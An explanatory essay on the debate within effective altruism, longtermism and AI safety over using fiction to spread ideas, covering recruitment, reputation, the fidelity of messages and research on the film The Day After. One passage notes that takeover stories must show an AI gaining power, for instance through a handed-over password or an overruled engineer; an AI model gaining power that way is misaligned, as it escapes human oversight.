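# Fiction as a tool for spreading AI safety and longtermist ideas, and its risks to the movement's reputation

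## Who is arguing about fiction, and what they want from it

Some people who worry about advanced AI and the long-term future want novels, short stories and films to carry their ideas to readers who will never read a research paper. Others in the same circles think that fiction distorts the ideas, takes up scarce time, and makes a movement that already looks odd look odder. They have argued about it for years, mostly on two discussion sites, the EA Forum and LessWrong. Several groups take part, but outsiders often treat them as one, which matters a lot when the concern is reputation.

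### The groups and their names

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find the ways of doing the most good, using evidence and reasoning. *Effective Altruism*, an explainer from the news agency AFP in October 2026, traces it to the philosopher Peter Singer's 1972 argument that if you would ruin your clothes to save a drowning child, you should also give up larger comforts to save strangers abroad, because distance should not matter. The movement's first big cause was global poverty, and it later took up farmed animals and global catastrophes. *Effective altruism in depth*, the movement's introduction to itself, counts tens of thousands of participants in more than 70 countries.

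Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. The psychologists Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2023) break it into three beliefs: that humanity may last a very long time and people should keep its future members in mind, that people alive now have a duty to protect them, and that present actions can make a difference. Longtermism grew out of EA, but plenty of EA work, such as paying for malaria nets, doesn't depend on any of these beliefs.

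An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. Nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI are the most commonly cited examples. Longtermists care about these risks more than almost anything else because extinction would end humanity's whole future, but people who aren't longtermists can also want to prevent extinction.

AI safety is work to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, including human extinction. People disagree about what the field includes. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that the simplest definition, which counts any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, fits badly with how researchers and organisations in the field talk. Under that definition, an engineer who tries to stop a diagnostic AI system from harming patients is doing AI safety, even if they have never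 heard of EA.

The rationalist community is a group centered on LessWrong that studies probability, cognitive bias, and how to arrive at true beliefs. The EA Forum's *Rationality community* lists existential risk among the community's interests and names the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as a main influence. Yudkowsky has warned since the 2000s that a superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity, and many EAs first took the danger seriously because of rationalists.

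The same people turn up across the movement, the moral view, the class of dangers, the research field and the online community. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a study of the field's forums, forecasts, papers and prize competitions, even argues that the groups have merged into a single "AI safety epistemic community", with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They also share funding. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that Coefficient Giving, a foundation with strong links to EA, has put more than $205 million into groups working on transformative AI since January 2024. (The foundation is also Transformer's main funder.) EA donors dominate AI safety funding, but AI safety does not dominate their giving. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP in *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell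 its own story* (2026) that it would be "false to say EA is AI safety", and that global health has for years received much more of the money.

If a story embarrasses one of these groups, the embarrassment probably won't spread far to the others among the general public, because most people barely know their names. Rethink Priorities surveyed about 5,600 US adults for *Wave 2 of Pulse* (2025). About 12% claimed to have heard of effective altruism, but only 1–2% could explain it even loosely. Only 5% claimed to have heard of longtermism, compared with 8% for "Globally Neutral Advocacy", a term the researchers had made up.

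People also react quite differently to the names when each comes with a short description. In one Rethink Priorities pilot study of about 1,200 UK adults, AI safety and pandemic preparedness ranked near the top of a list of ideas and causes, effective altruism a little lower, and longtermism far below everything else. The researchers estimated that about 70% of people would choose the next-lowest item over longtermism if given only those two. They warn against relying heavily on pilots, and a different description might have helped longtermism. Still, going by these numbers, a novel that made longtermism look ridiculous in Britain could leave AI safety's reputation largely unchanged.

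But the five names can look like one to reporters and officials who follow the subject for a living and already know who funds whom and who married whom. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, groups EA organisations and AI regulation together as a "Doomer Industrial Complex". AFP's explainer opens with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, denying that he is part of EA, then goes through the EA ties of his friends and family. Both surveys also predate the burst of press attention in autumn 2026, so the public may by now have moved some way towards the same view.

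### Four jobs for a story

People who argue for fiction tend to conflate four purposes. Each requires different readers, and a story could serve one very well while failing at the other three.

The first aim is to recruit a few talented people. The famous example is Yudkowsky's fan-fiction novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. On a smaller scale, the novelist Max Harms reports, in an essay published alongside his novel *Red Heart*, that several people in AI safety credit his earlier book *Crystal Society* with alerting them to the danger. One reader replied that the trilogy it belongs to was a major reason for their own concern and had led them to the work of the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Effective altruism in depth* says that only a few thousand researchers work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to further human values. In a field that small, a book that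 brought in twenty good researchers who would not otherwise have joined would be worthwhile even if it had no lasting effect on its other readers.

People are not good judges of what they would have done without a given book. Harms, who grew up on *Dune* and became a transhumanist, concedes that the same disposition might explain both the love of *Dune* and the transhumanism.

Informing the public requires a much larger audience and much less effort from each reader. The obvious recent example is *AI 2027*, a chronological account of how AI development might go over the following years. Harms has talked to many laypeople who read it to the end but would never have found the motivation to read a technical paper half as long. The number of people who come to worry about AI is now too easy a test of success, because many already do. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society,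 oppose more data centers* reports an October 2026 poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos in which 33% of Americans saw a high risk of human extinction from AI. A story does not have to introduce those people to the idea, but it can still improve their understanding of how extinction might happen. *What if the Precipice was a science fiction anthology?*, an EA Forum post that takes its title from the philosopher Toby Ord's book on existential risk, complains that popular films have taught audiences to see zombies as the main biological threat and oil drillers as the defence against asteroids. By that standard, a story for the public succeeds if readers can describe more accurately what might go wrong, which page views don't measure.

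To influence a decision-maker, a story only has to reach that one person. According to Harms, Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames*, a film in which a teenage hacker nearly sets off a world war, in the summer of 1983 and then ordered a security review that led to new federal policy on computer security. A commenter on the essay says the British health secretary Matt Hancock ordered 100 million vaccine doses instead of 30 million because of the film *Contagion*. It is hard to tell from an anecdote whether the decision would have been different without the film. A politician may have had three briefings on the same subject that month, but the film makes a better story. Harms acknowledges that another Reagan example, the supposed link between his missile-defence programme and an old spy film in which he had starred, may be a coincidence.

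The last use of fiction is to help insiders think, which requires no outside readers. The *Precipice* post observes that many people find it hard to imagine how an AI could gain enough power to do serious damage before any human stepped in. A writer can skip that step in an argument but has to fill it in for a story, perhaps by having somebody hand over a password or a manager overrule an engineer. Fiction succeeds at this if a researcher notices a gap in their own reasoning and changes a plan because of it. Weaker evidence is easier to find. *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, an Economist editorial republished in the Hindustan Times, remarks that many recent safety incidents resemble frightening scenarios from EA blogs of years ago. The resemblance suggests the bloggers had foresight, but we can't tell from it whether reading them helped anybody prepare.

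### What counts as fiction here

"Fiction" in this debate covers at least four forms, which differ in cost, reach and how much of the content the author vouches for.

A novel holds readers' attention the longest, but it can take years to write. Harms points out that readers can finish a 300-page thriller in a weekend, whereas few people ever read that much dry non-fiction at a stretch. Short stories take less work, and the *Precipice* post favours them because they give an idea room without tying writer or reader to a whole series. Fables, short tales built around a moral, are similar. The EA Forum's *EA art and fiction*, a running list of posts on the subject, includes the winners of a 2023 AI fable contest.

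A scenario is a dated, detailed account of a possible future, offered as a forecast or as an aid to planning. It uses plot and suspense, as fiction does, but its authors mean it as a claim about the world. People hold forecasters to their dates, so a scenario that proves wrong can damage its authors' credibility in a way that a wrong date in a novel would not.

Screen drama reaches the most people and is the hardest to get made. The EA Forum's *Effective altruism art and fiction* page gives a fair idea of what a movement can produce by itself. It includes a short film about the risks of superintelligence, an animated version of a fable called *The King and the Golem*, and a post about *Bequest*, "an EA-ish TV show that didn't make it". The Reagan and Hancock anecdotes both involve feature films with Hollywood budgets and stars. If those anecdotes are the best evidence that fiction influences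 powerful people, that evidence comes from a kind of film that the people in this debate mostly cannot make.

The movement could also recommend existing fiction instead of writing its own, which takes almost no effort and avoids the embarrassment of producing a bad book. Gertler (2026), in *"Art with EA Vibes" database*, began collecting books and films that touch on EA ideas and that most people would read or watch for fun, starting with 19 items.

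### Reputation with whom?

Critics of movement fiction worry that it could harm the movement's reputation, and even the *Precipice* post, which favours fiction, warns against becoming a "weird creative writing club". Reputation here covers three different judgments.

One part of the movement's reputation is seriousness, meaning whether people think the ideas deserve an expert's time. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed researchers who worried about existential risk as "very fringe". Another part is trustworthiness, meaning whether the speaker seems honest about evidence and aims. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared academics' wariness to suspicion of somebody "trying to recruit you to their religion". Fiction could add directly to that suspicion. A commenter on the *Precipice*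 post liked the idea of grants for established novelists, but worried that it might look like a sinister way to push an agenda. A third part is normality, meaning whether people would feel comfortable joining the movement or being seen with its members. The New York Post attacked the movement's normality with the phrase "wacky cult". Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* makes a friendlier version of the same criticism. It describes a San Francisco protest in March 2026 where the small crowd was mostly men, nearly all white, with signs that few passers-by could have understood.

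These judgments need not move together. A reader can find EAs perfectly honest and also very strange.

The people arguing about fiction care most about four audiences: potential recruits, journalists, officials and scientists. Potential recruits decide whether to join, and some get over a bad first impression. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher, told AFP that he at first found EA's turn to AI "a little bit off-putting", and that he had been totally wrong about it. But AFP interviewed him at an EA conference, where people who stayed put off were not present. Journalists supply the phrases that others repeat. Officials can exclude the movement altogether, and the Pentagon has pledged that the United States will "NEVER be an effective-altruist country". Scientists decide whether the work counts as science. They may have the least patience with fiction, since Transformer complains that AI safety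 has already given up much of the legitimacy that comes from peer review and academic training.

Almost none of this hostility began with a story. Rethink Priorities found that Americans who knew of FTX rated EA lower than those who did not. Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange, championed EA and went to prison for fraud. A White House memo accused the movement of preferring "shrimp over families", a jab at its work on animal welfare. The Daily Caller's "AI Doomsday Cartel" followed a series of public warnings about AI. Because the movement has so many other reasons to be unpopular, it is easy to blame a fan-fiction novel for damage that a fraud trial did. Showing that fiction did harm requires finding a recruit, reporter, official or scientist who thought less of a particular group because of a particular story.

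The same is true of the benefits, so anyone judging a book, contest or grant has to ask whether fiction helps separately for each purpose and each form. The answer has to include any harm to reputation, specifying whose reputation suffered and among whom.

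## The arguments for and against writing fiction for the cause

The *Precipice* post is a short piece by Jordan Warner, listed on the EA Forum as "Why I think the EA Community should write more fiction" and dated November 2020. It drew only 17 points and six comments, on a site where a few short stories have earned several hundred points each, but it briefly covers most of the later debate. Warner openly wanted the stories because they would be fun to read, and the other reasons came afterwards.

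### Warner's case and the replies to it

Warner mainly argues that every existential risk is already a science fiction premise. The Terminator films drew huge audiences to a story about hostile AI, and *Deep Impact* and *28 Days Later* did something similar for asteroids and plagues. Warner thinks it takes hard work to make the end of the world boring, and suspects that most EA writers are trying to do so. Warner also expects good stories to counter films about zombies and oil drillers better than careful articles can.

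Fiction could also improve the image of utilitarians, who judge actions by their effects on everyone's well-being and whose ideas have strongly influenced EA. Screenwriters mostly use them as villains, such as Thanos in *Avengers: Infinity War*, who kills half of all living things so that the rest will have enough. Warner would like to see a hero and a villain settle their dispute with a cost-benefit analysis.

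Against writing fiction, Warner lists lack of time, interest or talent, fiction's tendency to distort ideas, the chance that a plot gives somebody the idea for a bioweapon, and the worry that nobody will take the movement seriously. Writers can address the bioweapon risk by leaving out laboratory details, and the distortion by using stories to get people interested while other material supplies the facts. Warner responds to the worry about seriousness by adding to the warning about a creative writing club that fiction should never be a core activity. But Warner thinks a few bad stories would do little harm, because people already find the movement weird and science fiction is more respectable than it used to be.

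This argument supports writing fiction as a hobby, which needs no budget and doesn't have to be justified against spending on malaria nets. But Warner mainly hopes that fiction will change what the public imagines when it thinks about AI, and that means competing with Hollywood. The movement would need a programme with money and staff to do that, and the objections about time and reputation would then apply in full.

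One commenter doubted that even dedicated writers would reach many people. The commenter said that most published novelists sell fewer than 10,000 copies after years of part-time work, and that most of their readers would not be influenced very much. The commenter gave no source for the sales figure, but the number of readers affects whether a novel is worth the author's time. If a novel takes 1,500 hours to write and has 2,000 readers, the author spends 45 minutes per reader, about as long as it would take to explain the idea to each of them in person. With 10,000 readers, that falls to nine minutes each, which begins to look like a good use of time.

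Another commenter proposed finding and sharing existing fiction, since people write so much of it, from so many moral viewpoints, that some is bound to fit. Aaron Gertler, whose database of such works came up earlier, has a personal reason to agree. In a 2023 post listed on the EA Forum, he describes the documentary *Life in a Day* as the film that opened his heart to effective altruism. This approach takes little effort, but it works only if someone has already written the right book. Harms thinks almost nobody has done so for AI. He says that close to zero stories are grounded in the kind of AI that now exists, and that in most recent AI stories the AI behaves like an odd human.

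The commenter who suggested grants for established novelists gave Andreas Eschbach as a model. Eschbach is a German writer who works real science into his thrillers, and his *Lord of All Things* deals with the dangers of atomic-scale manufacturing. An author like him brings a large audience and proven skill, but the movement would have less control over the ideas.

### How a story might change something

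None of this explains why fiction should change anybody's mind or behaviour. Underwood, who had made his living for five years from self-published variations on *Pride and Prejudice*, was thinking of writing novels about AI and first tried to work out why fiction might have this effect. In *When can Fiction Change the World?* (2020), he identified four mechanisms.

Fiction can radicalise people who already agree. Northern readers of *Uncle Tom's Cabin* already mildly disapproved of slavery, but Underwood thinks the book helped make it the issue that decided their votes. Fiction can also create empathy for a new group, as American television did when it showed black and gay characters living ordinary lives. Longtermists would presumably want this for people who don't exist yet, though they are harder to portray.

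A story can expose readers to a point of view they have never encountered. Underwood read *Atlas Shrugged* as a teenager who was unsure whether God existed, and for the first time saw atheists who were happy and confident about their atheism. Fiction can also build a community. Science fiction gave people interested in engineering a way to meet in the early twentieth century, and *Atlas Shrugged* drew readers into circles devoted to Ayn Rand's philosophy.

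Underwood is quite pessimistic about fiction as a tool of mass politics. Opponents rarely read the book, and those who do tend to call it unrealistic. Readers who notice that an author is pushing a political view discount it. Changes in attitude can fade within a year, and stories about disaster can leave people too depressed to act. Even a successful book may only make one side of a deadlocked argument more passionate, which changes nothing if the other side can still block action.

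But he thinks the calculation is different for a cause that needs a few people to change careers or give away a lot of money, because it doesn't need the broad, shallow agreement that a democratic majority requires. So his analysis supports using fiction to recruit people much more than using it to inform the public.

He noted that people rely on fiction mainly where they lack experience of their own, and that AI researchers had daily experience of AI "being extremely dumb". Few researchers would describe it that way now. Members of the public also talk to AI systems, so novelists have less influence over what people think a chatbot is like. But nobody has experienced an AI takeover, so novelists have as much influence as ever over how people imagine one.

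Harms makes a more enthusiastic case in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Fiction*, the 2025 essay with the Reagan stories. He gives five reasons to expect fiction to persuade. One, discussed earlier, is that thrillers hold attention. Another is that readers argue less with a novel. Harms wrote several Chinese communist characters without feeling any need to refute them, and he expects readers to be similarly relaxed about characters whose views they reject. Novelists can also choose one answer to a question experts may dispute, such as whether some current AI systems want power or are only role-playing, and explore what follows. And most people respond more to a good joke or an exciting scene than to statistics.

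The remaining reason is the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to find a detailed account more believable than a general one, even though each added detail makes the account less likely to be true. Suppose a story about an AI takeover contains ten independent details, each with an 80% chance of being right. The chance that all ten are right is about 11% (0.8^10), yet the details make the story feel more real to a reader.

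Harms knows this is a strange thing to list as an advantage. He warns that all these powers, with the possible exception of lower defensiveness, can serve falsehood as well as truth. In one embarrassing example, he confidently told a high-status stranger at a party that the Disney corporation does not own Disney World. He had read this in a science fiction novel, where it was true, and remembered it as a surprising fact. No character had argued for it, so he had never had a reason to check.

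Harms thinks the danger is greatest in the background of a story and on subjects where readers lack the knowledge to disbelieve. Nearly everybody lacks that knowledge about advanced AI, so the readers who could learn most from an accurate novel are also those an inaccurate one would mislead most. He recommends that authors correct their own biases and mark what they are unsure about. A writer can point out an open question and give readers time to think about it before the plot answers it. This is hard to do, especially for authors who believe that the world is at stake and that they know the right conclusion.

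Authors writing for a cause also have good reason to keep their message in the background, but readers who later discover it may feel tricked. A commenter on the essay observed that fiction persuades best when it isn't openly didactic, and contrasted heavy-handed Soviet and Chinese propaganda films with American entertainment that spread a worldview without announcing one. Underwood makes a similar point about readers who discount an obvious message. Harms's own practice suggests a partial solution. He is open about working as a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit. Authors can say who they are and what they want without making the story didactic.

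### What stories do to beliefs about the future

Critics of fiction mostly accept this account of its power but object to its effect on people's judgment. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), which did much to define the subject, describes a "good-story bias". Films rarely show humankind suddenly going extinct, with no warning and no successor civilisation, because nobody would enjoy watching it. Yet the paper suggests that this may be much more probable than a war in which human heroes beat the robots. Screenwriters choose instead from the small set of catastrophes that involve a long and fairly even fight. People who have watched only such films may come to expect that a real catastrophe would also give them a chance to fight back.

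In the same paper, Bostrom nevertheless calls for more public awareness of existential risks, so that people can debate what to do about them. His argument is about which stories get told, and an author could respond by telling a different one.

Yudkowsky's objection applies to any story, however well informed. He considers it a fallacy to draw conclusions about the real world from statements that somebody invented for a story. He first named this fallacy in a 2003 talk, according to *Generalization From Fictional Evidence* (Nesov, Ravid and steven0461). In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Yudkowsky (2007) complained that when he tried to introduce the subject of advanced AI, more than half the time the first response was a reference to the Terminator, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots.

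Yudkowsky accepts that nobody takes these films for prophecy, but objects that a story has to follow a single path. A forecaster can assign probabilities to several outcomes and admit to not knowing, while a novelist has to choose one. Yudkowsky illustrates this with an unreadable parody in which a man boards an alien ship armed with a titanium sword (30% probability), an iron crowbar (20%) or a black disc from the ruins of Stonehenge (45%).

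Yudkowsky also argues that if the future could go in a vast number of ways, most of the work lies in finding the few that deserve attention. He measures evidence in bits, each of which doubles the odds in favour of a hypothesis. Suppose a very specific scenario, such as AIs keeping humans in capsules, starts with odds of one to 2<sup>100</sup>. After 98 bits of evidence, its odds are one to four. Another seven bits raise them to 32 to one, which is close to certainty. Nearly all the evidence is therefore needed just to make the scenario worth discussing. Somebody who asks "Will it be like *The Matrix*?" has taken the scenario from a film, without the 98 bits of evidence that would justify discussing it.

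Once someone brings up the film, people ask who would win the war and whether the machines would hate us, rather than how many different kinds of mind engineers could build or how much depends on the way the first one starts out. They also begin to treat the film's events as historical precedent. Yudkowsky once did this himself. When somebody cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel as evidence about brain-computer interfaces, he objected that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was arguing about a fictional person's medical condition.

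These are good arguments against using a story as evidence, but weaker ones against writing fiction at all. If people are going to picture AI through some film anyway, a story with a more plausible AI might lead them to better questions. Some in the movement would even keep the Terminator comparison. A 2022 EA Forum post titled "AI Risk is like Terminator; Stop Saying it's Not" earned 189 points. An anthology, as Warner's post imagines, could also reduce the problem of showing only one path, because ten writers can depict ten incompatible futures. Readers would still not get probabilities, but they would find it hard to mistake any one story for the forecast.

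How much the objection matters also depends on the story's purpose. It is most serious for fiction that aims to inform the public about what AI will do. It is much weaker against a novel that teaches a way of thinking, because readers can test the method on their own problems. Yudkowsky's own *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, which he began in 2010, is such a novel.

### How much of the message survives

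Another worry is that an idea may change as readers pass it on. *The fidelity model of spreading ideas* (Vaughan, 2017) explained why the Centre for Effective Altruism had become sceptical of the mass media. The model starts from the party game in which players whisper a message along a line and laugh at how it has changed by the end. Effective altruism consists of many connected and qualified ideas, so a channel that strips out the qualifications leaves people with ideas that are similar but not the same.

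Vaughan's example is earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate more. The philosopher William MacAskill wrote a 15-page journal article about it, and a colleague wrote a 100-page master's thesis. These covered questions such as who would otherwise have taken the job and which skills a person might build in it. When the idea reached the newspapers, far more people read headlines like "Join Wall Street. Save the world" than read MacAskill's article.

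Vaughan rates a channel by how many ideas and how much nuance it can carry, whether the audience is in a state of mind to reconsider anything, and whether the speaker can adjust in response to feedback. An argument on Twitter fails on all four criteria, while a long conversation does well. The model does not deal with novels, but it is fairly easy to apply to them. A novel has room for many ideas and some nuance, and if Harms is right about defensiveness, its readers are in an unusually good state to reconsider. A printed book can't adapt, but an author who publishes online chapter by chapter can see what readers misunderstood and respond in later chapters. This puts a novel well above a headline and somewhere below a conversation. The centre turned from the mass media towards books and podcasts as better alternatives, although it presumably had non-fiction in mind.

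A novel's message is probably lost later, when readers describe the book to other people. A reader who spends twenty hours with a novel may understand it well but still tell a friend "it's the one where the AI kills everybody". When people retell an argument, they reduce it to its conclusion, but they reduce a novel to its plot, which may have little to do with what the author wanted to say.

Vaughan uses the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt's distinction between awareness of EA and inclination towards it to explain how a distorted version of EA could do harm, rather than just being less useful than a faithful one. If publicity raises awareness without making people more favourable, the movement may gain some members now but lose others who would have joined had they met a better version first. On this view, a bad novel can harm the movement as well as waste its author's time.

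Staying silent is also risky. *Why we're getting the fidelity model wrong*, by a campaigner who has advised politicians on social media, accepts the model but rejects the conclusion that the movement should keep off low-fidelity channels. If the movement stays away, other people will describe it there, and newcomers will meet an "almost you" that may put them off the real one. The argument is about social media, but it applies at least as well to fiction, because studios will go on making films about AI whether or not anyone in AI safety writes a story.

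### Three claims about dilution

Vaughan also mentions the fear that EA could become so diluted that agreeing with it hardly differs from agreeing with everybody else, but is unsure how serious the danger is. People who say that fiction would dilute the movement may mean this, or they may mean that fiction uses up resources or attracts the wrong members. These are separate factual claims, and each needs its own evidence.

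The claim about time and money is the most straightforward, and it depends on what the writers would otherwise have done. Warner compares writing with watching Netflix, and if that is the real alternative, writing takes almost nothing away from other useful work. But an AI engineer who commented on Harms's essay was choosing between fiction and side projects in technical AI safety, and thought the odds of becoming a successful author were worse than those of succeeding with a startup. Harms advised treating fiction as a sideline, ideally alongside useful technical work. Testing the claim would require asking writers how many hours they spent and what they gave up. Grants are easier to judge, because a funder usually knows which application came next on the list.

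Writing fiction is fun, and an appreciative forum audience makes it more rewarding. People will therefore do it in hours they would never have given to research, but they are also likely to overrate its value. Bostrom warned in 2002 that moral effort tends to drift towards "feel-good projects" and away from the work most likely to prevent the worst outcomes. He added that existential risk is especially prone to this because reducing it offers so few emotional rewards.

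Testing the claim that fiction blurs the message requires measuring what readers believe afterwards. A researcher could ask people to explain how an AI might cause a catastrophe, give some of them a story and others an article, and ask again some months later. The researcher could also question a friend to whom each reader had described the story or article. The fair comparison is with what these people would otherwise have known, which in many cases is the plot of a Terminator film, so a story that leaves them with a rough and partly wrong idea may still be an improvement.

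Testing the stronger version, that a bad first encounter makes people harder to persuade later, requires a two-stage experiment. rsturrock (2021) designed one in *Effective outreach*. Participants would first see strong arguments for EA, weak ones or something unrelated, and the researchers would then measure how receptive they were to EA principles. If weak arguments left people less receptive than unrelated material did, that would support the claim. Replacing the weak arguments with a clumsy short story would test it directly for fiction. Without such results, the claim that bad stories put people off for good is a plausible guess.

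One argument against using fiction is that it attracts people who love the stories. They might join for the company and the in-jokes, and gradually turn a movement for doing good into a fan club. This objection describes the same process as Underwood's fourth mechanism, community building, but disapproves of the community that results. Testing it would require recording what first brought people in, then comparing, several years later, whether they had stayed, what jobs they had taken and how much they had given. A survey of members would miss everybody who read the story, disliked it and went away. Those people matter a lot if the charge is that fiction narrows the movement to a certain type of person.

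Supporters and critics may not even agree on which type of person they want to attract. One commenter in the debate about weirdness argued that extremely weird people provide most of EA's expected value, and that getting more of them could be worth driving away quite a few others. Anyone who thinks AI safety needs more ordinary people at its protests would see the same result as damage.

### Are they weird enough already?

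That debate began with Wildeford (2014), in *You have a set amount of "weirdness points". Spend them wisely*. He argues that people tend to dismiss ideas that sound absurd, whatever the evidence, and to let one strange trait colour their view of everything else about a person. So he recommends treating weirdness as a limited budget. An advocate who asks friends to give half their income to MIRI, go vegan, sign up to have their bodies frozen and support open borders will fail, but might succeed by choosing one of these and being conventional in other ways. If he is right, every odd short story leaves the movement with less of that budget for AI risk, though he said he did not think the evidence was very strong.

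His critics replied that the amount isn't fixed, because an unusual opinion can attract people who share it and radicals can make moderates look reasonable by comparison. One critic also objected that "weird" lumps together seeming unserious, untrustworthy and unrealistic, which call for different remedies. In 2022, the year FTX collapsed, Wildeford commented that his advice had suited a young movement without credibility, and that EA could now "afford to be weird".

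Warner had gone further in 2020, replying that people already think the movement is weird, so a few bad stories won't matter. Whether this argument holds depends on how people form an opinion of a group from the many things they hear about it.

If people take a rough average of how weird the things they hear about EA are, Warner is right. When someone who has heard 50 things about EA, each scoring six out of ten for weirdness, hears about a novel that scores ten, the average rises from 6 to about 6.1, which nobody would notice.

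But if they remember only the most quotable item, the same novel raises the score from six to ten, because the 50 more ordinary facts don't count. Reporters nearly follow this rule, since they have limited space and want a detail that readers will remember. Their readers may never hear the rest. Warner's reply fails in this case because being fairly weird already doesn't protect the movement from the effect of something weirder.

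Wildeford's budget leads to a third answer, in which Warner's premise is a reason for caution. If people already think the movement is weird, it has used most of its budget and should be more careful with the rest.

*The economy of weirdness*, a 2015 essay that sets out seven rival models, gives Warner some support. In one model weirdness is local. Being strange in a particular way drives off the people who mind, and after that it does no further harm, because the people who remain are used to it. This seems to describe life inside the movement fairly well, and it explains why a forum regular might sincerely believe that another odd story does no harm. But that familiarity doesn't help with officials and scientists who are meeting the movement for the first time. In another model weirdness is divisive, which suits anyone who needs strong support from a few people. A trait that 90% of the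 population dislikes can be worth having if the other 10% love it. That may be a good trade for recruitment, but it's a terrible one for persuading a legislature.

A commenter on that essay described how one visible trait can turn a movement into a caricature. If every environmentalist on television has green dreadlocks, viewers stop seeing eccentric individuals and see a tribe that has nothing to do with them. The commenter thought EA was safe for the time being because its members shared no oddity that outsiders could see, but that a stereotype might be possible in ten years. The "wacky cult" headlines appeared about ten years later.

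A novel could still harm the movement's reputation, even though critics can already cite a fraud conviction, which is more quotable than any novel. The conviction is the most damaging evidence about the movement's trustworthiness, but a novel could do more than anything else to make the movement look unserious. That might matter even to a scientist who never cared about cryptocurrency.

Most fiction poses little reputational risk under the most-quotable rule. People can only quote a story they have heard of, and by the commenter's own estimate of readership, hardly anybody will hear of most of these. The "few bad science fiction stories" that Warner had in mind are therefore about the safest kind. The risk comes from successful stories that are also strange and easy to mock in one sentence.

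## What fiction did for the nuclear and climate campaigns

The campaigns against nuclear weapons and climate change have already had the kind of professional films and novels about catastrophe that Warner wanted for existential risk, some with huge audiences. Researchers have measured how a few of these works affected people's beliefs. The effects were mostly small, and one favored the campaign's opponents.

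### The Day After

On 20 November 1983, at a very tense point in the Cold War, the American network ABC showed the television film *The Day After*. In the film, a nuclear war destroys Kansas City and survivors nearby die of radiation sickness. Overpeck (2012), in *Remember! it's Only a Movie!*, puts the audience at about 100 million, a record for a television film.

ABC's executives described *The Day After* as apolitical. The network made it without help from the Defense Department, which wanted the script to blame the Soviet Union for the war, and cut a reference to the new American missiles in Western Europe. None of the characters expresses a political opinion. But the screenwriter, Edward Hume, relied entirely on works that supported disarmament or dwelt on the destruction a nuclear war would cause. One was a short film by Physicians for Social Responsibility (PSR), which activists were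 already showing at their meetings.

The nuclear freeze movement, which wanted to halt the build-up of nuclear weapons, had therefore influenced the film without making it. It prepared for the broadcast as if for an election. Local groups obtained advance copies, organised viewing parties and handed out discussion guides. PSR's members appeared on more than 150 television programmes and 100 radio programmes around the time of the broadcast. One activist boasted that ABC was doing "a $7 million advertising job for our issue". AI safety groups are unlikely to get a better chance to see how a story can affect public opinion.

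For *Before and after the day after*, Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986) telephoned random samples of Americans on the evening ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a film about nuclear war, both before and after it aired. They also looked at how many people contacted the White House, Congress, ABC, counselling services and antinuclear groups. The film did not transform views of nuclear war or defence policy, and no new antinuclear crusade followed. The one surprise was that President Reagan gained support, as presidents often do in a national crisis.

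One likely reason is that polls in 1982 had already found as many as eight in ten Americans in favour of a freeze, so the film could not add many more. About as many doubted that the Soviet Union would keep to one, and the film did nothing to reassure them. Another likely reason is that the film showed a horror without recommending a policy, which left the government free to supply its own. As soon as it ended, Secretary of State George Shultz appeared on ABC. He agreed that nuclear war was unacceptable and said that America kept nuclear weapons to make sure nobody used them. A frightened viewer could reasonably conclude that Reagan was already working on the problem.

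*Fallout From The Day After* (Schofield and Pavelchak, 1989) found much larger changes on other questions. The researchers surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. In the second survey, people thought about nuclear war more, saw less chance of surviving it, were less keen to survive it, and had less confidence that their own political actions could help prevent it. Yet they were more likely to say they intended to do something against nuclear war, especially if they had watched the film. Many of the changes appeared in people who had not watched it, which the researchers put down to the publicity.

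The timing of their baselines helps reconcile the two studies. By the evening of 20 November, Americans had been reading about the film for weeks. Crossen and colleagues' baseline already included any effect of that coverage. Schofield and Pavelchak took theirs earlier, so the change they measured included any effect of the coverage, along with the effects of anything else that happened in those weeks. Neither team could find a proper control group, because most adults in the country had watched the film and the rest had heard about it.

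Intending to act is also much easier than acting. About 100 million people watched The Day After, and ABC's switchboards took about 1,000 calls. Overpeck describes a news programme that followed two politically active families, one for the nuclear freeze and one against it. Neither family changed its views. The family that supported deterrence called the film propaganda, and the other thought it would wake up complacent people.

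Conservatives were also wrong to predict mass hysteria. PSR's doctors cleared their appointments for the following day, but the telephone hotlines stayed largely quiet. *Emotional Responses to a Televised Nuclear Holocaust Film*, a 1986 telephone survey of parents the night after, found that the film had not been very upsetting overall, although older children were more upset than younger ones.

### Leaders who watched films

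A film that hardly moves the public might still influence a president. Reagan watched *The Day After* at Camp David six weeks before the broadcast. In his *Diary Entry* for 10 October, Reagan (1983) called it "very effective" and said it "left me greatly depressed". The rest of the entry gives less support to the claim that the film ended the Cold War. Reagan wrote that he couldn't tell whether it would help the "anti nukes", and that his own reaction was that America must do everything it could to have a deterrent and to see that there was never a nuclear war. Gizmodo concludes that he thought the film vindicated his existing policy.

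Reagan became more conciliatory towards Moscow from the autumn of 1983. Luc-André Brunet, the historian interviewed in The Open University's *The Day After 40 years on*, thinks people are too ready to credit *The Day After* for this because Reagan had been an actor. There were other reasons for alarm in those months. The Soviet air force shot down a Korean airliner in September, and in November the Soviet military nearly mistook a NATO exercise for a nuclear attack. Reagan wrote in his memoirs, as Overpeck summarises them, that the film brought home to him that nobody could win a nuclear war. But he responded by speeding up research on missile defence and continuing to put new missiles in Europe, neither of which the freeze movement wanted.

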